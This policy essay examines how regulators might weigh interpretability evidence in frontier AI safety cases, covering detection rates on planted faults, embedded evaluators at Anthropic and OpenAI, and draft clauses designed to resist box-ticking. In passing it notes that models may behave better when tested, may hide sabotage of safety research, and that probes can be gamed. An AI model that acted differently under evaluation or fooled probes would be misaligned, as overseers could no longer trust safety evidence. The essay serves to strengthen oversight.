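Regulators will usually see interpretability evidence as part of a safety case, a format that some safety engineers distrust. After Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review found that such documents had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

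Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". The comparison proves little on its own, because drilling at sea is dangerous however it is regulated.

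Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. They reject as false another common objection, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. For frontier AI, however, this objection is often true. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that published work on AI safety cases mostly tries to justify a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. Interpretability evidence gathered just before release has the weakness they describe, because the developer argues that the model is safe on the grounds that researchers looked for a fault and found none.

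Feakins and colleagues also discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who worries that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Interpretability findings leave a lot of room for biased reasoning. A team that needs to show a model has no dangerous goals may decide that an ambiguous feature represents fiction about deception rather than deception itself. AI also presents a difficulty that aircraft do not, because a model may perform better when engineers are testing it.

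The review of DeepMind's case shows both the weakness of the format and its use. DeepMind had stated the premise that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe and found a counterexample in which nobody needed stealth, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The reviewers could challenge the premise because DeepMind had stated it, but the work took six people about four person-months in total, a long time for a developer waiting to release a model.

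### Findings that block and clean results that do not permit

A regulator could limit the weight of interpretability evidence by counting unfavourable results more heavily than favourable ones. Konrad and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for their deployment standard as a whole, in which failure on a required component blocks authorisation, while success only lets the authority consider it. Applying the rule to interpretability evidence alone is an inference from their proposal and from Nanda's view that interpretability tools are better at showing misalignment than at ruling it out.

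The rule makes sense because people can investigate a reported problem, whereas a clean result gives them nothing specific to follow up. If researchers report a feature linked to sabotage, others can suppress that feature, look for the behaviour it should produce and test rival interpretations.

False alarms are the main drawback. If only 10 models in 1,000 are faulty, an inspection that catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag 9 faulty models and 99 sound ones. A regulator who banned every flagged model would be wrong 11 times out of 12. It would be more reasonable to pause the release until the developer had explained the finding. Even that could be contentious, since one commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence.

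The rule also rewards developers for not inspecting their models, because a company that never looks will never have a finding to explain. The regulator can avoid this only by having outsiders inspect the model or by requiring the developer to do it, and a compulsory scan with an unproven tool brings back the problems that Amodei described.

### The case without its interpretability evidence

A regulator could also require the safety case to hold up without its interpretability evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the nearest published proposal, suggesting that decision-makers list the claims they consider most important and note which they could remove without changing the decision. Making this a condition for release is an extrapolation that goes well beyond the paper's proposal.

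*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) separates "alternative" arguments, in which each piece of evidence supports the claim independently, from "complementary" ones, in which each piece covers a different part of it. If one piece is lost, an alternative argument still gives some confidence in the claim, while a complementary argument leaves part of the claim unsupported. The rule would apply this distinction by allowing interpretability evidence only in alternative arguments.

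Anthropic's overall rating of Opus 4.6 would probably stand without the interpretability evidence, but its case against hidden sabotage of safety research would be weaker. If future models recognise tests more reliably, behavioural evidence will weaken and more arguments will fail without interpretability evidence. Developers would then have to rely on safeguards that work even if the model is hostile, or delay the release.

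Ignoring good evidence is also a mistake. If an inspection had a 90% detection rate, a regulator who disregarded a clean result would treat a 1.2% risk as 10%. The rule is therefore most defensible while detection rates for frontier models are unknown.

### A detection rate before any credit

Under a third limit, a regulator would give a clean result no weight until the developer had measured the detection rate on planted problems. Seth and Sankarapu come closest to proposing this. In their pilot, an independent body would set minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and the developer could not negotiate them down. The limit itself is an inference from their proposal and from Bloomfield and Rushby's way of weighing evidence.

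A test with only a few planted problems leaves the detection rate uncertain. A method that finds three out of three could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence bound. A cautious regulator who used that figure in the example above would lower the risk only from 10% to about 7%. The method would have to find 29 out of 29 to justify a figure of 90%, and about 370 out of 370 to justify the 99.2% implied by Nanda's standard. The developer would also have to inspect some unaltered models to measure false alarms.

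Planted faults can be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 163 medical models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditor found it without looking inside the model (a correlation of 0.79). A developer could therefore get a high detection rate by planting faults that models readily put into words. An outside body should choose the faults and keep them secret until the inspection is over.

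Even when test cases are selected fairly, a method may not perform as well outside the test. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that test results can support regulation only if a causal theory links them to future performance. Physics provides such a theory for cars, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will normally do so at 30. There is no comparable theory to show that a method which finds planted biases will also find a goal that arose by accident. This is a good reason to give a method's measured success rate less weight, but it doesn't justify preferring a method whose success rate has never been measured.

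### Evidence that expires

A regulator should also stop giving weight to clean results when the model changes. A probe responds to a pattern in one model's activations, and further training can move or alter that pattern. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that interpretability findings apply to particular models and do not certify overall safety, and recommends keeping records tied to specific model versions.

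Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state in every safety case how long it remains valid, and that DeepMind also explain in its own what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They note that when a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the critical level. Yet developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that a model must lack for the safety argument to hold, such as awareness of its own situation, because these abilities make products more useful. Konrad and colleagues similarly want organisations to decide in advance what would cause them to withdraw a system. One could infer from these proposals that interpretability evidence should expire automatically after any change in the model or its training.

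Developers update their models often, and a full investigation of each update could take longer than the update itself. A less demanding rule would require them to repeat the planted-problem test after a small change and the whole search after a large one. That rule would need a definition of "large", and developers would have an incentive to describe major retraining as a series of minor updates.

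### What the limits would do to research

Together, the first two limits could make interpretability a bad investment for a company that cares only about getting its models approved, because finding a problem could delay a release but a clean result could never secure one. Developers would still have other reasons to do the research, such as finding bugs, and Anthropic inspected Opus 4.6 although no law required it to, but less careful companies might stop.

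That would be a serious loss. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that regulators lack a causal theory of how these models behave, interpretability is one of the few fields that might eventually supply one. Government funding can replace some of the private incentive, but university teams have less access to the newest models than the companies that build them do.

The requirement for a measured detection rate could restore part of the reward. In the example above, raising the rate from 10% to 50% cuts the risk after a clean result from 10% to 5.8%. A regulator could recognise that improvement with a shorter review or less frequent reporting, without letting it decide the release. No published proposal discussed here includes this arrangement. The arrangement would also encourage gaming, and Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce the internal patterns a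 probe looks for without making the model safer.

For now, a regulator should barely change its estimate after a clean result from a tool with no measured detection rate. If the rate has been measured, the regulator should change its estimate by about as much as the formula implies, using the cautious end of the range and a further discount for faults unlike the planted ones. Requiring a case to be sufficient without this evidence has little downside while the tools miss most hidden problems, but the requirement would be hard to justify if independent tests showed that the tools found nearly all of them.

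## How can a requirement be written so that it resists box-ticking?

A firm can meet a vague requirement without serving its purpose, because hardly anything would count as breaking it. The AI Act's "sufficiently transparent" has this weakness, and so would a rule that a frontier model be "sufficiently interpretable". Drafters can make box-ticking harder in several ways, most of which already appear in some law, contract or proposal. Each has drawbacks, and a determined firm can usually get around any single one.

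### A question and a reader

The bank examiner accepted a letter written for an applicant as evidence that the bank understood its model. A rule can prevent this mistake by stating what question an explanation must answer, who needs the answer and what they will do with it. Sovrano and colleagues sorted the AI Act's explanation duties in roughly this way, by who receives the explanation, whether it covers one output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after the decision.

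American guidance on software that advises doctors is a good model. As Konrad and colleagues describe it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. An inspector can test this by giving a doctor some faulty recommendations and seeing whether she notices.

The rule should also specify what the explanation will be used for. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial task. An explanation that supports good decisions on one task may therefore be no help on another. Being this specific makes the law long, since it needs a separate duty for each reader and use, and a firm can still ignore any question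 the drafters didn't think of.

### Answers that do not count

Regulation B's list of insufficient reasons lets an examiner find some breaches just by reading a letter. A rule for frontier models could similarly treat "our investigations found no evidence of dangerous goals" as insufficient unless the developer also reported what it had searched and how often its method finds such goals when they are present.

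A list of unacceptable reasons covers only the evasions that its drafters have already seen. If a regulator rules out "internal policies", a firm can write "overall profile" instead, and the regulator has to amend the list. A list also doesn't exclude a reason that is specific but false.

### A test with a published result

Somebody has to change the input and rerun the model to catch a false reason. A rule can require that experiment and make the firm publish the result. New York City's Local Law 144 already has a similar requirement for hiring software. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a recent bias audit, a summary of the audit is public and candidates have received notice. However, the audit tests the tool's outcomes rather than explanations of its decisions.

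Sovrano and colleagues envisage lawyers and engineers setting the minimum standard for each property of an explanation before the engineers choose a method. The order matters because a firm that chooses the method first can argue for whichever standard its tool meets.

Firms are tempted to improve any published number without improving what it measures. The CV company's overall figure of 94% for behavioural accuracy was correct, but the success rate for people with career gaps was 40%. The tester should therefore choose which groups to report separately, after the firm has finished its explanation tool.

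### Who runs the test

A developer that writes its own test will know which faults to look for, whereas an outside tester can keep the questions secret. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a benchmark called AILuminate, whose makers keep reserve sets of prompts so they can rotate them. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Konrad and colleagues would publish the marking scheme and the list of failure types but withhold sensitive tests. They would also have evaluators report their disagreements instead of averaging them out.

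Secret questions are of limited use if the tester sees only the finished product. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company developing it long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

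### METR inside Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, two developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's staff started at Anthropic in August, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had "employee-like access". The six-member team could use internal tools on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

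A report three weeks later showed how these terms work in practice. It covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than the internals of its models, but an evaluator checking an interpretability claim would face the same terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

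METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know METR's verdict and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR.

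METR still used its access to do more than endorse Anthropic's report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded that factor. Readers with only the public version could not have noticed this difference.

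METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report. It found that one section did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced a narrower programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme covers Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

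Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
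| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, evaluations and raw chains of thought, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the November report | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
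| What the evaluator can disclose about those limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how the restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which matters a great deal if Apollo Research is right that the worst risks arise from those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, outside the company's management, will receive the full findings, but no regulator will.

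Apollo Research faces a different restriction and cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

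Goodfire's part is the closest to interpretability. Its researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training. They will publish some findings, but OpenAI says their main audience is its own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little help in judging a claim that OpenAI has looked inside a model and found nothing wrong.

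### What a law could add to voluntary access

All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published priorities and principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay, but a statute should cap it. Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

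A law could let the assessor choose the questions and require the developer to send the unredacted report to the regulator. The European court handled trade secrets similarly in the phone-contract case. The public version of the report would state how each redaction affected the conclusions. The law could also specify the depth of an audit using a published scale, such as the four "AI Assurance Levels" defined by AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026.

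Wider access makes leaks more likely, and few people have the skills to use it. Even full access also doesn't let an evaluator refute a claim as vague as "we take interpretability seriously". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

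### Searches that failed

A published result can mislead when the developer has left out its other attempts. Suppose a tool finds half of all planted faults, and a developer tests it on ten batches of ten faults each. The tool has an 85% chance of finding at least seven faults in its best batch. A developer that reports only that batch can then claim a detection rate of 70% or more without inventing anything.

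The remedy is to require a record of every search when it begins, and later a public list that includes abandoned searches and any behaviour nobody could explain. The OpenAI pilots contain a weaker version of this, in which Apollo Research will list the questions it could not assess and Transluce will list the requests OpenAI refused.

Full disclosure could show an attacker, or a later model that trains on the published text, where the inspection is weakest. It also takes researchers' time, and some may avoid speculative searches if every failure goes on record. The regulator could receive the complete list while the public gets the totals.

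### Consequences and expiry dates

Local Law 144 also shows the limits of requiring only disclosure. Konrad and colleagues point out that an employer who publishes a bias audit showing a persistent disparity does not have to stop using the tool.

Konrad and colleagues propose that each organisation name in advance the results that trigger withdrawal, the person who decides and the deadline. A severe penalty for a bad result would encourage firms to choose easy tests or stop testing, so the penalty for not testing should be at least as severe as the penalty for failing. For a credit model, a proportionate consequence might be to require staff to make all refusals until the explanations pass.

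Methods also go out of date, so a drafter can put the required outcome in the statute and the test in a schedule that the regulator can amend. If the schedule lapses after two or three years, officials have to reconsider the method even when nobody has complained. The FRONTIER Act's power to revoke a verification organisation's licence over obsolete methods would serve the same purpose. But regular review creates uncertainty for firms and gives them repeated opportunities to lobby for a weaker test.

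### Requiring a simple model

Sometimes the better rule is to forbid opaque models. The case for this is strongest when a decision greatly affects someone's life, the data fit in a table and a simple model predicts about as well. Criminal sentencing can meet all three conditions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, subject to limits and cautions. Konrad and colleagues cite later research that found COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs for defendants in one Florida county.

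A law could require an inherently interpretable model for such decisions unless the supplier shows, on unseen cases, that its opaque model is better by a stated margin. If the opaque model is better by less than that margin, the law would rule it out, and more people would receive wrong decisions.

Firms could evade this rule too. A lender might publish a ten-line scorecard that gives most of the points to one line, a "behaviour score" produced by a neural network. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to every input that is itself a prediction.

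### Requiring no explanation

A regulator can rely on results when somebody can observe them quickly and completely. American road-safety rules require makers and operators of automated vehicles to report specified crashes, whether or not anyone can explain the software's decision. It is hard for a company to present a crash as a success. A faithful account of why the car turned left would add little for a regulator comparing crash rates, although an engineer might need it to repair the fault.

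This approach works less well for credit and hiring, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It also does little for someone whose record contains an error. One alternative is to give refused applicants no reasons but a right to a new decision from a person who has not seen the score. That might be enough for a €10 phone contract, but a mortgage applicant would have to argue against grounds she doesn't know, and the second decision-maker might read the same faulty record and agree with the model.

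Even Konrad and colleagues, the critics of the "open-box fallacy", expect affected people to be able to obtain reasons as well as appeal.

### Verification Coverage

Their own proposal, Verification Coverage, is a report on whether an organisation can check and control one particular use of a system. It has six components, each of which scores 1 if it is "present and sufficiently documented" and 0 if it isn't:

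*coverage = min[v(1), v(2), v(3), v(4), v(5), v(6)]*

The lowest score decides, so a single 0 withholds authorisation, but six 1s do not guarantee it.

Suppose a bank has excellent explanations, which an outside tester has confirmed by rerunning the model, but does not monitor the model after launch.

| Component | What it asks | The bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the authorised purpose? | 1 |
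| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures or changes after launch? | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Has the bank fixed in advance what would make it withdraw the model? | 1 |

An equally weighted average of the six scores would be 0.83, which looks respectable even though the lowest score is 0. Konrad and colleagues allow an organisation to publish an average for convenience, but never in place of the separate scores.

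The strict rule gives a sensible answer here. Suppose a large employer closes and thousands of reliable borrowers start new jobs. The model keeps refusing them for "short time in present job". Every letter faithfully reports the model's reason, and the applicants may understand it perfectly. Better letters would not help, because a short time in a job no longer shows that these borrowers are unreliable, and nobody at the bank is checking for such changes. The components also depend on each other, since a promise to withdraw the model when its errors pass a certain level cannot be kept if nobody counts the errors.

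Konrad and colleagues rate five existing areas of regulation as high, medium or low on the same components. American credit law rates high on contestability but low on monitoring, while employment rules rate low on revocation. Every area has at least one low rating, and criminal justice has four. The ratings are the researchers' diagnostic judgements, not measurements or findings about legal compliance. If a low rating counted as 0, a firm that did only what the law required would fail in all five areas.

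The weakest-decides rule has a drawback when the alternative is also bad. If a hospital has no appeals procedure, the rule could keep out a diagnostic model that outperforms the available doctors. Konrad and colleagues would still let a doctor use such a model for advice when a check is missing, provided a named person remains accountable.

### Ticking the six boxes

Most of the indicators that Konrad and colleagues suggest can be satisfied on paper. For monitoring, they look for a statistically valid surveillance plan. The bank could write one, score 1 and never read the monthly reports. For revocation, it could promise to withdraw the model if more than half of all borrowers defaulted. Scoring each component as present or absent makes this easier, because a good appeals system and a barely adequate one both score 1. Since one 0 blocks the deployment, the bank has a strong motive to turn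 any 0 into a 1 with as little work as possible.

Some of the indicators resist box-ticking better than others. The contestability indicator includes response times and appeal outcomes, so a bank that had rejected all 400 of its appeals would have to disclose this. Konrad and colleagues also rely on independent assessors, a record of their disagreements, and withdrawal of authorisation when a check fails.

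An assessor could also test each component in use. She could feed simulated defaults into the monitoring system without warning and time how long the bank takes to react, or submit an appeal based on a known error. Such tests would cost more than reading the bank's documents, and the published proposal does not include them.

### A clause for credit decisions

Suppose a draft law says that "the system shall be sufficiently interpretable". The clause below is an illustrative replacement for that wording in credit decisions, not the text of any law or published proposal.

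> A lender that uses a model to refuse credit shall name in the refusal letter the inputs that most lowered the applicant's score, relative to the average of a comparison group that the lender registered in advance. The letter shall name each input separately and state a change to those inputs that would have led to approval. Each year an assessor appointed by the regulator shall rerun the model in use on 200 refusals from each applicant group that the assessor selects. A letter passes if the stated change produces an approval and if resetting an unnamed input to the comparison group's average never raises the score more than resetting a named one. The lender shall publish the pass rate for each applicant group. If any rate is below 95%, staff shall decide all refusals until a new sample passes. This test lapses after three years unless the regulator renews it.

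The registered comparison group stops the bank from choosing a convenient reason for each applicant. Testing the unnamed inputs would expose a hidden deduction like the one in the CV screener. A sample of 200 is large enough to be useful. A lender whose letters are right 97% of the time would fail by chance in about one test in 25, while one whose letters are right 90% of the time would pass in about one in 100.

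A bank could still comply with the clause without serving its purpose. It could tell every applicant that she would have been approved with twice the income, which may be true but doesn't help her. It could split "time in present job" into three overlapping inputs, so that resetting one hardly changes the score because the other two preserve the deduction. The assessor would have to know which inputs were related and reset them together. The bank could also discourage weak applicants from applying, since the clause covers only refusals. Even a letter that passes every part of the test may name an input that is a proxy for sex or race, so the clause does not replace a test for discrimination.

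### A clause for frontier models

The second replacement is also an illustration. It applies when a developer wants to use a clean result as evidence. Like Amodei's disclosure proposal, it leaves inspection voluntary.

> A developer that releases a frontier model shall state whether it inspected the model's internals for each dangerous tendency on the regulator's list. If it cites a clean result, it shall publish which parts of the model and which inputs it examined, how many searches it began and abandoned, and any relevant finding it could not explain. It shall give the regulator the full record. An assessor appointed by the regulator shall test the same method on 30 versions of the model with planted faults and 30 without, without telling the developer which are which. The developer shall publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate with their 95% confidence bounds. It shall not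 cite the clean result as evidence of safety unless the lower bound of the detection rate exceeds the upper bound of the false-alarm rate. The figures expire after one year, or sooner if further training changes the model.

Suppose the method finds 15 of the 30 faults and wrongly flags 3 of the 30 sound versions. Its detection rate is 50%, with a lower bound of about 34%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%, with an upper bound of about 24%. The developer may cite its clean result, but a regulator who initially put the risk at 10% would lower that estimate only to about 8.8% using these two bounds, compared with 5.8% using the measured rates. Preparing 60 versions of a frontier model would take considerable computing power and staff time, and repeating the exercise after every round of training could delay useful safety fixes.

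The easiest empty response is to write "no inspection" beside every item on the list. This is honest and at least lets the public compare developers, but it defeats the purpose if every developer does it. A developer that did inspect its model could record thousands of trivial searches so that the few important failures were hard to find in the totals, or it could call its early attempts "debugging" and start the official count later. Its chief executive could also mention the clean result in an interview, and a court might not treat that as citing evidence.

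A developer could also tune its method to the kinds of faults that assessors usually plant. Changing the faults each year would make that harder. But assessors cannot check how closely the planted faults resemble a dangerous goal that arose by accident in a frontier model until someone has found and studied one.
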